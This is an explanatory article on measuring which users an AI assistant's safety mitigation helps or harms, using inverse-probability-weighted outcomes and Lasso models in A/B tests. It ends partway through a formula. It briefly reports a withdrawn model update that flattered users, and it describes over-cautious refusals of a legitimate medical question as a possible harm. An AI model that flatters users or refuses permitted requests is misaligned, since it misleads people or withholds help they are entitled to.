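# Estimating which users a safety mitigation helps or harms: weighted outcomes and linear effect models in A/B tests of AI assistants

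## A/B tests of AI assistants and the effects they estimate

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns a product's users to either a changed version (the treatment) or the existing one (the control) and then compares the two groups. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT use A/B tests to decide whether to release a new model or feature to everyone. The main result is the change's average effect on some measure across all users in the test. That average can hide harm to one group of users if other users gain enough to offset it.

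One family of statistical methods searches for groups of users whom a change helps or harms. The analyst weights each user's outcome by the inverse of the probability of being assigned to that user's arm (treatment or control), then fits a linear model that predicts the size of the effect from the user's traits, with a penalty that keeps the model small. Weighted outcomes are noisy. When the change concerns safety, the central question is whether this noise hides small but real effects, or whether the harder limits are the rarity of serious harm, the small size of the affected groups and errors in the conversation labels.

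### A mitigation that could help or harm

A safety mitigation is a change a developer makes to an assistant to reduce harm. It may be a new model version, a filter, a warning, or a rule that sends some conversations to a different model. OpenAI deployed one on October 3, 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize and support people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior.

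OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later mitigation. When signs of danger build up within or across conversations, the model responds more carefully by trying to calm the situation, withholding harmful details or steering the user toward something safer. A separate model writes short factual notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, to carry context from one conversation to the next. In internal tests that simulated long, high-risk conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also checked for too much caution in ordinary chats and found that, on average, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

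In a simplified, invented mitigation of the same kind, the assistant answers more cautiously when a conversation shows signs of distress. This could help a user who sends several despairing messages late at night and then asks about the dangers of a medicine, because the assistant would leave out the details and urge the user to call somebody. It could harm a user with a long-term illness who says they are frightened and asks a practical question about a dose. That user would get no answer and might be less willing to ask next time. An analyst who counted only dangerous answers would measure the benefit to the first user but miss the harm to the second.

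### How developers run the tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate model. The model first goes through offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts, with no real users involved), hands-on trials by experts, and safety evaluations. If it still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. OpenAI published this account after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and had done well in its A/B test. The post doesn't specify how many users are in these tests. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a test on 1% of them would include more than nine million people.

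Software assigns users to groups and logs the data. OpenAI, already a Statsig customer, announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that it was buying the company, whose platform runs A/B tests and switches features on for some users and off for others.

*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test at Google Labs in unusual detail. The product turns written requests into designs for app and web screens, and the test added a planning step meant to make the designs more varied. The procedure would be the same for a safety mitigation. A hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for a given input, assigned each signed-in user's ID to one of 1,000 buckets. For the first four days, each arm received 1% of users, which limits how many people encounter an unforeseen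 fault. After that, 100 buckets got the existing version and 100 got the new one, while the other 800 stayed outside the comparison. Because the ID does not change, a returning user stays in the same arm.

Other developers report similar arrangements. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe tests of Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that typically gave each arm 10% of traffic and ran for a week. They chose that share to balance speed, risk and statistical power. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports that the social platform RedNote also hashes user IDs and gives each group 10% of traffic. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, call randomized experiments the "decision standard" for changes meant to raise engagement. They propose a way to ration these experiments,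 since each one ties up traffic for seven days and teams have more candidates than slots.

Some developers randomize conversations instead of people. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports tests of a software-writing agent that assigned each new conversation a version at random, so one user could encounter several. This works tolerably well for comparing ratings of separate coding tasks, but badly for the distress example. A user who gets a stiff answer under the treatment on Monday may keep quiet about their feelings under the control on Thursday, so the control data would include an effect of the treatment.

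The outcomes come from logs, automated graders and users' ratings. Zhang and colleagues used all three, but had far fewer ratings than logged tasks. The logs recorded completion rates, waiting times and server errors for 3.39 million tasks over 54 days. A language model checked 87,416 conversations for requests to fix or redo something, and found them in 37.91% of conversations in the control arm and 38.05% in the treatment arm. Nobody had validated this grader against human labels. Users volunteered only 6,112 ratings, on more than four million screens. Thumbs-down ratings per 1,000 screens fell by 14.6%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 32.8% to a rise of 3.5%, so the direction of the change remained uncertain even in a test of that size. Developers can also ask users for ratings, as in the software-agent tests, which relied on ratings from 1 to 5 and collected at least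 150 per version over two to three weeks.

Choosing an outcome is harder for a safety mitigation than these examples suggest. Both Meta papers measure engagement, but a distressed user whom the assistant persuades to call a friend may well use the assistant less that week. Zhang and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with projects that a user visited only once. They declined to call an increase in these projects good or bad, because one visit can mean immediate success or early abandonment. Nie and colleagues track faults that excessive caution would produce, including false refusals and a preachy tone, but they measure them offline on a curated set of prompts, so the scores can't show which users would have encountered these faults.

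OpenAI has measured safety outcomes during live tests. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports how often the new models gave undesired responses in sensitive conversations. OpenAI cautions that the error bars are wide because such responses are extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the assistant, GPT-5.1 Thinking improved with high statistical confidence, while GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to get worse, with low confidence. The estimates for self-harm were too uncertain to show much about either model.

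Later documents give less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that the company saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experimentation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, makes the same statement about its model, although the model's score on a benchmark of simulated self-harm conversations had dropped from 0.967 to 0.901. Both findings may be correct, since the benchmark uses deliberately difficult conversations, which are rare in live traffic. But neither statement includes an uncertainty interval, so readers cannot tell how large an increase the tests could have missed. The statements also don't separate results by user group.

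### Potential outcomes, the average effect and the CATE

Statisticians define the effect that such a test estimates using potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a user would have under the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome the same user would have under the control. In the distress example, Y is 1 if at least one of the user's conversations in the four weeks after assignment ends with the user in distress and without usable help, and 0 otherwise. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the mitigation prevents such an ending, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference.

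Nobody can observe this effect for any individual, because each user lives through only one of the two versions. Tran, Burghardt and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a survey of methods, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. What an experiment can recover is averages. The average effect, or ATE (for average treatment effect), covers everyone in the test:

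ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E stands for the mean over users. The conditional effect, or CATE (for conditional average treatment effect), is the same mean among users who share given traits. If X stands for a user's recorded traits and x for particular values of them, then

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The average effect is the mean of the CATEs, with each group counted in proportion to its size, and this is why it can mislead. Suppose that 100,000 users enter a test of the cautious answers, half of them with a history of conversations about a long-term illness and half without, and suppose that the true rates of bad endings are these:

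| Users, by topics of earlier conversations | Number of users | Bad endings under control | Bad endings under treatment | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term illness | 50,000 | 3.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 |
| Long-term illness | 50,000 | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0 |

If the company rolled out the mitigation to all of these users, 500 fewer people in one group would have a bad ending, and 500 more in the other group would. A dashboard with only the bottom row would show no change. The company might then drop a mitigation that protects half of its users, or ship it believing that it harms no one.

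A favorable average can also hide harm to some users. Suppose that a mitigation raises the rate of a harmful outcome by 5 percentage points for 2% of users and lowers it by 0.2 points for the other 98%. The average effect is 0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 0.2, or about −0.1 points. The mitigation appears slightly beneficial, although the harm to each user in the small group is 25 times the benefit to each of the others. Tran and colleagues caution that the effect on a particular user may differ even from the CATE for users with the same traits.

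### Why the allocation probability is known

The last quantity needed is the allocation probability, p, which is the chance that a user is assigned to the treatment arm. It is also called the propensity score. In a randomized test, the company knows p because its own code sets it. The value depends on which users the analysis includes. Zhang and colleagues gave each arm 1% of all users for the first four days and 10% after that. Because the arms were equal in size throughout, p was always 0.5 among the users they compared. If a company gives the treatment to 1% of users and compares them with everyone else, p is 0.01.

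If a company instead offered cautious answers as a setting, users who are struggling might switch it on more or less often than others do. The company could not say by how much, because it does not record everything that drives the choice. Any difference in outcomes between users with the setting on and users with it off would mix the effect of caution with differences between the people. An analyst would have to estimate p from the traits the company had recorded and assume that nothing important was missing. Random assignment avoids this problem because a hashed ID is unrelated to a person's state of mind, so the arm is independent of Y(0) and Y(1). With observational data, the analyst must assume that this independence holds given the recorded traits, an assumption Tran and colleagues list as ignorability.

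Estimating effects also requires overlap and no interference. Overlap means that p is strictly between 0 and 1 for every user. If the company sends all users under 18 to the cautious version, the test provides no information about the effect on them. No interference means that one user's outcome does not depend on another user's arm. This assumption is usually reasonable for private conversations, though two people who share an account would violate it.

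### Traits must date from before assignment

Randomization makes the two arms alike, on average, in everything that was settled before users were assigned, but it does not ensure that they stay alike afterward. Tran and colleagues therefore define the traits in X as "pre-treatment" features. Analysts of A/B tests can easily break this rule because the most tempting ways to divide users rely on data from the test period.

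Only treated users can see the cautious message, so the control arm has no group that matches those who saw it. Users in both arms can show distress during the test, but the mitigation can change which users do. Suppose that 1,000 users in each arm become distressed, 200 severely and 800 mildly. Suppose also that the mitigation changes nobody's outcome, so 30% of the severe cases and 5% of the mild ones end badly in either arm. The log labels a user as distressed only after several worrying messages. In the treatment arm, the change of tone leads 400 typical mild cases to drop the subject before the label appears. The control arm then has 1,000 labeled users and 100 bad endings, a rate of 10%. The treatment arm has 600 labeled users and 80 bad endings, a rate of 13.3%. An analyst who compares the labeled users would wrongly conclude that the mitigation raises the rate of bad endings by 3.3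 percentage points.

Published metrics can have the same weakness. The "engagement depth" that Nie and colleagues report is the average amount of use among users who used the product at all during the test. If a change drives away the lightest users, depth rises even though nobody has used the product more. Their companion metric, engagement breadth, counts everyone. Good records from the moment of assignment also help explain odd results. In the Google test, the daily count of active users, summed over the 54 days, was 1.3% lower in the treatment arm. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether people had left or the arms had been uneven from the start, and they write that finding out would require user-level logs of assignment and retention.

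Many usable traits remain. Past usage can be measured by the number of active days in the month before assignment. Subscription plan is easy to record, and it can also determine which model a user gets: OpenAI's August 2026 update gave Free and Go subscribers a different default model from Plus and Pro subscribers. Language is usually available too. Age band is often a guess, since OpenAI applies extra protections to users it believes may be under 18. The analyst should use the guess recorded on the day of assignment, in case it changes after later conversations.

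For the distress example, the topics of earlier conversations are probably the most informative trait, and the most sensitive. Safety summaries written before assignment would be statistically valid to use, but OpenAI says that it uses them only for serious safety concerns and keeps them for a limited time, so using them in an analysis would need a separate decision about privacy. New users have no history, and the analyst should mark them as new instead of entering zeros. Zeros would make a new user with a serious illness look like a light user who never asks about health.

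## Turning a randomized test into a linear model of who responds

Suppose the company has tested the cautious answers and knows thirty yes-or-no traits of each user, all dating from before assignment. It wants to learn which traits go with benefit and which with harm. With only two groups of users, an analyst could compare the arms within each group. But thirty traits define about a billion combinations, and almost all of them would contain no users. Regression avoids this problem by pooling information across combinations, but it needs a number to predict for each user. The analyst would like to use each user's effect, Y(1) − Y(0), but the data don't contain it. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) provides a substitute that can be badly wrong for any one user but is right on average.

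### The weighted outcome

The weight depends on the user's arm and on the allocation probability p:

W = (T − p) / (p(1 − p))

Here T is 1 for a treated user and 0 for a control user. For a treated user the numerator is 1 − p, so W is 1/p. For a control user it is −p, so W is −1/(1 − p). Multiplying an outcome by W therefore divides it by the probability of being assigned to that user's arm, and reverses its sign if the user was in the control arm. The weights are +2 and −2 in an evenly split test, and +100 and about −1.01 if only 1% of users get the treatment.

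The mean of the weighted outcome Y·W among users with traits x equals the CATE, and the proof takes four lines. A share p of these users are in the treatment arm, where Y·W is Y(1)/p, and a share 1 − p are in the control arm, where it is −Y(0)/(1 − p). So

E[Y·W | X = x]

= p · E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] / p − (1 − p) · E[Y(0) | T = 0, X = x] / (1 − p)

= E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y(0) | T = 0, X = x]

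= E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x] = CATE(x)

The probabilities cancel between the second line and the third. The last line holds because random assignment makes the arm independent of Y(0) and Y(1), and overlap keeps the denominators above zero. The proof needs no assumption about how outcomes depend on traits. It also holds if p differs between groups, such as 10% in one country and 50% in another, as long as the analyst uses the right p for each user.

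We can check this with the earlier example of users with a long-term illness. Bad endings occurred in 3% of them under treatment and 2% under control. With an even split, the mean of Y·W is 0.5 × 0.03 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.01, which matches the one-percentage-point harm in the table.

Regression estimates the mean of one column given other columns. The mean of Y·W given the traits is the CATE, so an analyst can estimate the CATE by regressing Y·W on the traits with ordinary software. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, call Y·W a transformed outcome and see this ease of use as its main attraction.

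A single value of Y·W is still a poor estimate of the mitigation's effect on that user. In an evenly split test, a treated user with a bad ending gets +2, although no true effect can exceed 1. The user gets +2 even if the conversation would have ended just as badly under control, in which case the true effect is 0. Every user without a bad ending gets 0. The column is therefore noisy, but analysts can remove much of the noise.

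### Eight users by hand

Suppose a test has eight users and p = 0.5. Four used the assistant heavily in the month before assignment, and four used it lightly. Y is 1 for a bad ending.

| User | Earlier use | Arm | Y | W | Y·W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy | Treatment | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | Heavy | Treatment | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | Heavy | Control | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | Heavy | Control | 1 | −2 | −2 |
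| 5 | Light | Treatment | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 6 | Light | Treatment | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 7 | Light | Control | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 | Light | Control | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The mean of Y·W is (2 + 0 − 2 − 2) / 4 = −0.5 for heavy users and 2/4 = +0.5 for light users. With a single yes-or-no trait, least squares reproduces the two group means, so the fitted model is

effect = 0.5 − 1.0 × heavy

where "heavy" is 1 for a heavy user and 0 for a light one. Because Y counts a harm, a negative effect is good news. The mitigation appears to help heavy users and harm light ones, while the average effect over all eight is zero.

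Comparing the arms directly gives the same answers. Half of the treated heavy users and all of the control heavy users had a bad ending, a difference of −0.5. As Athey and Imbens point out, the weighted mean equals the difference in means only when the treated share within a group is exactly p, and here it is one half in each group, as required. Without user 4, the weighted mean for heavy users would be (2 + 0 − 2) / 3 = 0, while the difference in means would still be −0.5. This happens because the weights are correct on average over all possible random assignments but don't adjust for the actual one.

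### A penalty that removes traits

With thirty traits instead of one, least squares would give every trait a coefficient, most of them produced by chance. The Lasso is a linear regression that charges for the size of the coefficients. Guan, Fujita and colleagues (2025), in *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments*, apply it to weighted outcomes. Before any denoising, the objective for n users and k traits is to choose the intercept a and the coefficients b₁ to bₖ that minimize

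(1/2n) Σᵢ (YᵢWᵢ − a − b₁Xᵢ₁ − … − bₖXᵢₖ)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₖ|)

The sum over users measures how badly the model fits. The penalty λ (lambda) multiplies the total size of the coefficients. The intercept is not penalized, so the model can always include the average effect.

With a at its best value, the objective for the eight users is 0.125(b + 1)² + λ|b| plus a constant, where b is the coefficient on heavy use. When b is negative, the slope is 0.25(b + 1) − λ, which is zero at b = −1 + 4λ. A penalty λ of 0.05 therefore shrinks the coefficient from −1.0 to −0.8, and a penalty of 0.25 or more sets it to zero.

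| Penalty λ | Coefficient on heavy use | Fitted effect, light users | Fitted effect, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.15 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient b reaches exactly zero because the penalty grows at the same rate, λ, however small b already is. Moving b away from zero improves the fit at a rate of at most 0.25, so if λ is at least that large, no move improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients instead. The growth rate of that penalty shrinks toward zero as a coefficient does, so ridge regression shrinks coefficients without removing them.

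Anyone repeating the calculation should check how their software defines the objective. The course notes *Chapter 8 Lasso* use 1/n where Guan and colleagues use 1/2n, and with 1/n, a penalty of 0.1 is needed to bring the coefficient to −0.8.

The penalty's effect also depends on the units of the traits. *Estimating treatment effect heterogeneity in randomized program evaluation* (Imai and Ratkovic, 2013) follows the standard practice of centering each trait on its mean and dividing by its standard deviation before the fit. The eight-user calculation skipped this step. With standardized traits, a penalty of 0.05 would bring the coefficient only to −0.9 in the original units, and reducing the coefficient to zero would take a penalty of 0.5.

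Rescaling makes a large difference for small groups. Suppose a fraction q of users share a trait, their effect differs from everyone else's by d, the test is very large, and the model has no other traits. Without rescaling, the trait drops out once λ reaches q(1 − q)d. With rescaling, it drops out at √(q(1 − q)) × d. In the earlier example, a mitigation harmed 2% of users by 5 percentage points and helped everyone else by 0.2, so d is 0.052. Without rescaling, a penalty of about 0.001 removes that group's trait from the model. Long-term illness, which splits users into two equal groups whose effects differ by only 2 points, stays in the model until the penalty reaches 0.005. With rescaling, the thresholds are much closer, at about 0.007 and 0.010, but the trait of the small, badly harmed group still drops out first, so a zero coefficient is weak evidence that a group is safe.

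### Choosing the penalty

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the users at random into equal parts (Guan and colleagues use ten), fit the model with a given λ on all but one part, and use it to predict Y·W for the users in the remaining part. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the squared errors. They do the same for a range of λ values, choose the one with the smallest average error, and refit the model on all the users.

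The method works even though nobody has seen an effect, because the expected squared error in predicting Y·W is the sum of two quantities. One is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the CATE, averaged over users. The other is the variance of Y·W among users with the same traits, which doesn't depend on the model. The penalty with the smallest expected error therefore also brings the model closest to the CATE. Athey and Imbens tested this kind of score in simulations with known effects. It ranked competing estimators in the same order as their true errors in five of six settings, although it made the differences between them look smaller.

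In leave-one-out cross-validation on the eight users, the model without a penalty has a mean squared error of 3.11. The error is 2.61 when the penalty is so large that heavy use always drops out of the model, and no smaller penalty does better. Cross-validation would therefore choose the model with the same effect for everyone, even though the two groups differ by a full point in the data. That choice is sensible with four users per group, but in a real test, cross-validation can also remove a true difference if the weighted outcomes are noisy enough.

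### Traits that stand in for each other

Many user traits are correlated. For example, heavy users are more likely to pay for a subscription, and people with a long-term illness are older on average. According to the guide to glmnet, a software package for fitting these models, the Lasso tends to keep one of several correlated traits and discard the others.

Suppose all four heavy users in the example have a paid plan and none of the light users do. With a penalty of 0.05, the model can put −0.8 on heavy use, −0.8 on the paid plan, or −0.4 on each. All three options give the same predictions and the same total penalty, so the data cannot determine which is right. When traits are strongly but not perfectly correlated, there is a single best answer, but adding or removing a few users can change which trait it contains. If a company concludes from such a model that "the mitigation harms users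 on the free plan", the effect may actually be on light users. The distinction would start to matter if the company cut the price of its paid plan and many light users signed up.

One remedy is the elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties. According to the glmnet guide, an even mix of the two tends to keep or drop correlated traits together. The resulting list of traits is longer but less likely to leave out the one that matters.

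Neither penalty can show that a trait causes the difference in effects, because the company randomized the mitigation but not the traits. A coefficient of −0.8 on heavy use means that the mitigation had a better effect on heavy users than on light users, but a light user who began to use the assistant more would not necessarily start to benefit.

### What linearity and sparsity assume

The model assumes that the CATE is linear, meaning that the effect is an intercept plus a fixed amount for each trait, and sparse, meaning that most of those amounts are zero. Guan and colleagues place no such restrictions on the outcomes. In their simulations, the outcome without treatment includes sines, squares and logarithms of the traits, while the effect is a linear function of 5 of the 50 traits.

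An effect can depend on fewer traits than the outcomes do, because whatever the two arms share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose that the risk of a bad ending depends on late-night use, recent distress and twenty other traits, and that the cautious answers add one point to this risk for users with a long-term illness and subtract one point for everybody else. Predicting the effect on a user then requires knowing only whether they have a long-term illness, even though predicting their outcome requires all of the traits. Kato and Imaizumi (2023), in *CATE Lasso*, call this property implicit sparsity. They fit a separate linear model to each arm and apply the penalty to the difference between the two sets of coefficients, so the outcome models can involve any number of traits.

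For rare harms, the cancellation may well fail. Suppose a mitigation prevents one bad ending in five for every kind of user. It would lower a risk of 3% by 0.6 percentage points and a risk of 0.1% by 0.02 points. Measured in points, the effect depends on every trait that the baseline risk depends on, so it is no simpler than the outcome. Measured as a ratio of risks, the effect is 0.8 for everyone. *A Simple Method for Detecting Interactions…* (Tian, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of its method that estimates this ratio. Percentage points are still the better unit for a company that wants to count the people a mitigation would harm.

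A linear model can be useful even when the true CATE is not linear. Tian and colleagues show that, as the sample grows, an unpenalized regression of weighted outcomes converges to the linear function closest to the true CATE in mean squared error. How well that function approximates the CATE depends on the columns the analyst supplies.

These assumptions produce a model that people can read. Guan and colleagues applied a denoised version of the method to a 2006 voting experiment in Michigan. About 38,000 people received a letter saying that their neighbors would be told whether they had voted, and about 191,000 received nothing. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. The model of who responded fits in a table of nine numbers. The effect was larger for older people and slightly smaller for men, and household size made practically no difference. Compared with people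 who had voted in none of five earlier elections, the effect was higher by 2.8, 4.4, 7.0, 6.7 and 2.1 points for those who had voted in one, two, three, four and five of them. A product manager can check a table like that against common sense. Guan and colleagues suggest that people who always or hardly ever vote have settled habits, which a letter is less likely to change. The penalty did little to shorten the table, since the researchers supplied only a handful of traits and no coefficient was exactly zero.

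The researchers gave each number of past votes its own yes-or-no column, which let the model show the effect rising and then falling with voting history. A single column for the number of votes would have forced the effect to follow a straight line. A line fitted to the six estimates, weighted equally, rises by 0.7 points per past vote and puts the largest effect among people who had voted all five times, although their estimated effect was the second smallest.

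The same limitation could hide harm from a safety mitigation. Suppose the cautious answers raise the risk by 1 point for the third of users with the fewest active days and for the third with the most, and lower it by 2 points for those in between. The best straight line through these effects is flat, at zero. A linear model with active days as its only column would estimate no average effect and no difference between users, even with a very large sample. Splitting active days into bands would reveal the pattern.

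A linear model also misses harm that occurs only when two traits coincide, such as harm to new users who write in a language the assistant handles badly. The analyst can add a column for each pair of traits, but with 30 traits that means 435 more columns. In Guan and colleagues' error bound, the required penalty grows with the square root of the logarithm of twice the number of columns. Going from 30 columns to 465 raises the penalty by about 29%, which makes weak effects somewhat harder to keep. An analyst with a specific worry, such as harm to new users in one language, does better to add only that pair.

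### Where the pieces came from

The weights come from survey statistics. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) covers surveys in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. Dividing each selected member's value by that member's chance of selection, then adding the results, gives an unbiased estimate of the population total. An A/B test is, in effect, two such surveys of the same users. The treatment arm samples the outcomes all users would have with the mitigation, and the control arm samples the outcomes they would have without it. Subtracting one estimate from the other and dividing by the number of users gives the mean of Y·W.

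Social scientists contributed the view that finding out who responds is a problem of choosing variables. In studies of a job-training program and a get-out-the-vote campaign, Imai and Ratkovic kept the original outcome and modeled it with two sets of terms, one for the traits themselves and one for the traits combined with the treatment. Each set has its own Lasso penalty, because the treatment combinations usually predict the outcome only weakly and a shared penalty would favor traits that predict it strongly. Guan and colleagues object that this approach requires a correct model of the baseline outcome. Regressing weighted outcomes requires neither separate penalties nor a baseline model, because the regression contains no baseline terms.

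Medical statisticians combined the weights with the Lasso. For trials with an even split, Tian and colleagues code the arms as T = +1 and −1 and regress 2YT on the patients' traits, an idea they credit to a Harvard doctoral thesis. With that coding, 2YT equals Y·W at p = 0.5. They also found that leaving the outcome alone and multiplying every trait by T/2 gives the same coefficients. This form extends to logistic regression and survival times, where altering the outcome would not work. They tried it on 393 breast cancer patients, using the activity of 5,000 genes to predict who benefits from tamoxifen. A Lasso fitted to 180 patients kept seven genes. In the other 213, the resulting score separated those who did better on the drug from those who did worse (p-value 0.004). A conventional Lasso with both baseline and treatment terms kept one gene, and its score did not significantly separate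 the two groups (p-value 0.29).

The economists Athey and Imbens used the transformed outcome with regression trees, which divide users into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. They treated it mainly as a benchmark for their own causal trees, because it uses the information about who got the treatment only to build the weights. Their draft misprints the formula as a difference between the outcome and the treatment indicator, but Tran and colleagues' survey has the correct product. Guan and colleagues returned to the linear model and the Lasso, and added the denoising step. They recommend their method only for experiments, because it requires a known p.

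## Why weighted outcomes are noisy and how the noise is removed

Suppose the company also asks users to rate their well-being from 1 to 5, and the average answer is 4. In an evenly split test, a treated user who answers 4 gets a weighted outcome of +8, and a control user who gives the same answer gets −8, even if the mitigation affected neither of them. Over many users these numbers mostly cancel, but any remainder looks like an effect. If 100 users all answer 4 and chance puts 53 of them in the treatment arm, the mean weighted outcome is (53 × 8 − 47 × 8) / 100 = +0.48, which looks like a gain of about half a point even though every user gave the same answer. When a coin toss assigns each of 100 users, the split is at least this uneven about 60% of the time.

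### An effect part and a baseline part

Guan and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the weighted outcome in two:

Y·W = (Y(1) − Y(0)) · T·W + Y(0)·W

The first term is the mitigation's effect on the user multiplied by T·W. T·W is 1/p for treated users and 0 for control users, so it averages 1, and the first term averages to the effect. The second term is Y(0), the outcome the user would have had without the mitigation, multiplied by W. W averages zero, because p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 0, and random assignment makes it independent of Y(0). The second term therefore averages zero in every group of users and adds only noise. It is usually much larger than the first term, because a mitigation changes most outcomes by far less than their typical size.

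The first term has some noise of its own. In an even split it is zero for half of the users and twice the effect for the other half. A little algebra collects all the noise in one place:

Y·W = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [(1 − p)·Y(1) + p·Y(0)] · W

Each user's weighted outcome is the user's effect plus W times a blend of their two potential outcomes. For a user who would answer 4 in either arm, the effect is 0, the blend is 4 and W is +2 or −2, so the weighted outcome is +8 or −8, as above. If the analyst could predict the blend, they could subtract W times that prediction from the weighted outcome.

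### How much of the variance is removable

Among users with traits x, let μ1 and μ0 be the mean outcomes under treatment and control, and σ1² and σ0² the variances. The variance of the weighted outcome among these users is

Var(Y·W | X = x)

= E[Y²W² | X = x] − (μ1 − μ0)²

= (σ1² + μ1²)/p + (σ0² + μ0²)/(1 − p) − (μ1 − μ0)²

= σ1²/p + σ0²/(1 − p) + B*²/(p(1 − p))

where B* = (1 − p)μ1 + pμ0, the mean of the blend. The second line uses the fact that a variance is a mean square minus a squared mean. The third holds because a share p of users have a squared weight of 1/p², and similarly for the control arm. In the last line, the terms in μ1 and μ0 combine into a perfect square.

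The σ terms measure how much outcomes vary among users whose recorded traits are identical, and no reweighting removes them. *When is the estimated propensity score better?* (Su, Mou and colleagues, 2023) compares inverse weighting with the efficiency bound, which is the lowest variance that an estimator of the average effect can generally reach in large samples without further assumptions. The bound includes the σ terms and the variation of the CATE across users. The variance from weighting by the known p exceeds the bound by exactly the average of B*²/(p(1 − p)), and an analyst can in principle remove all of this excess.

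The size of the removable term depends on the outcome. The table covers the case of an even split, a negligible effect and the same mean for every user.

| Outcome | Necessary variance | Removable variance | Total divided by necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being from 1 to 5, mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 4 | 64 | 17 |
| Thumbs-up, given by 80% of users | 0.64 | 2.56 | 5 |
| Harmful outcome, 0.15% of users | 0.00599 | 0.000009 | 1.0015 |

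An analyst who leaves the noise in the well-being scores needs 17 times as many users for the same precision. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate b, the last column is 1/(1 − b), which is close to 1 when the outcome is rare. These ratios are the same for any p if the arms have similar outcomes, because an uneven split multiplies both kinds of variance by the same factor.

Weighting therefore adds noise mainly to common outcomes and hardly any to rare harms. Rare harms are still hard to study because the effects are small compared with the noise. In the last row, the weighted outcome has a standard deviation of 0.077, while a mitigation that prevented one harm in five would have an effect of only 0.0003. Almost all of this variance would remain in any analysis of the overall rate alone.

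### Adding a constant changes the noise but not the effect

Adding a constant c to every outcome adds c·W to every weighted outcome. The effect stays the same because W averages zero, and the spread of outcomes doesn't change either. But B* shifts by c, which changes the removable variance. Herren and Hahn (2023) derive the same squared term for finite samples in *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation*. They call weighting by the true probability "perverse" because its variance "increases unboundedly as the data are shifted away from the origin".

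An analyst can therefore reduce the noise by centring the outcome. Subtracting 4 from every well-being score lowers the ratio in the table from 17 to 1 and removes the spurious effect of 0.48 among the 100 users. Counting thumbs-down instead of thumbs-up lowers the second ratio from 5 to 1.25. The choice of coding can also add noise. If a team records safety as 1 for "no harm" and 0 for "harm", the outcome has a rate of 99.85% and the variance of the weighted outcome is 667 times the necessary amount, although the reverse coding contains exactly the same information.

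A plain comparison of arm means doesn't have this problem, because a constant added to both means cancels. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes inverse weighting in a randomized trial as numerically identical to that comparison. This holds when a trial fixes the treated share at exactly p, but assigning users by hashed ID only makes the share close to p.

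One remedy is to replace the known p with the share of users in each group who were actually assigned to the treatment arm. Herren and Hahn show that this removes the squared term, because it turns each group's weighted mean into a difference in arm means. Splitting users into groups that are unrelated to the outcome reduces precision somewhat. With many traits, the analyst has to estimate the probability by regressing the arm on the traits. Su and colleagues find that this is more precise than using the known p only when the number of users is large compared with the square of the number of traits. Even then, it removes only the noise that a linear function of the traits can capture.

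Centring with a single constant also leaves noise behind when groups differ. Suppose well-being averages 3.5 among users with a long-term illness and 4.5 among other users, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. After the analyst subtracts 4 from every score, each group's mean is still half a point from zero, and the variance is 1.25 times what it needs to be. Removing the remaining noise requires subtracting a different constant for each kind of user.

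### The denoised IPW-Lasso

The method that Guan and colleagues propose adds two columns to the regression of weighted outcomes on traits:

Y·W = (linear model of the effect) + α₁·W + α₂·B(X)·W + error

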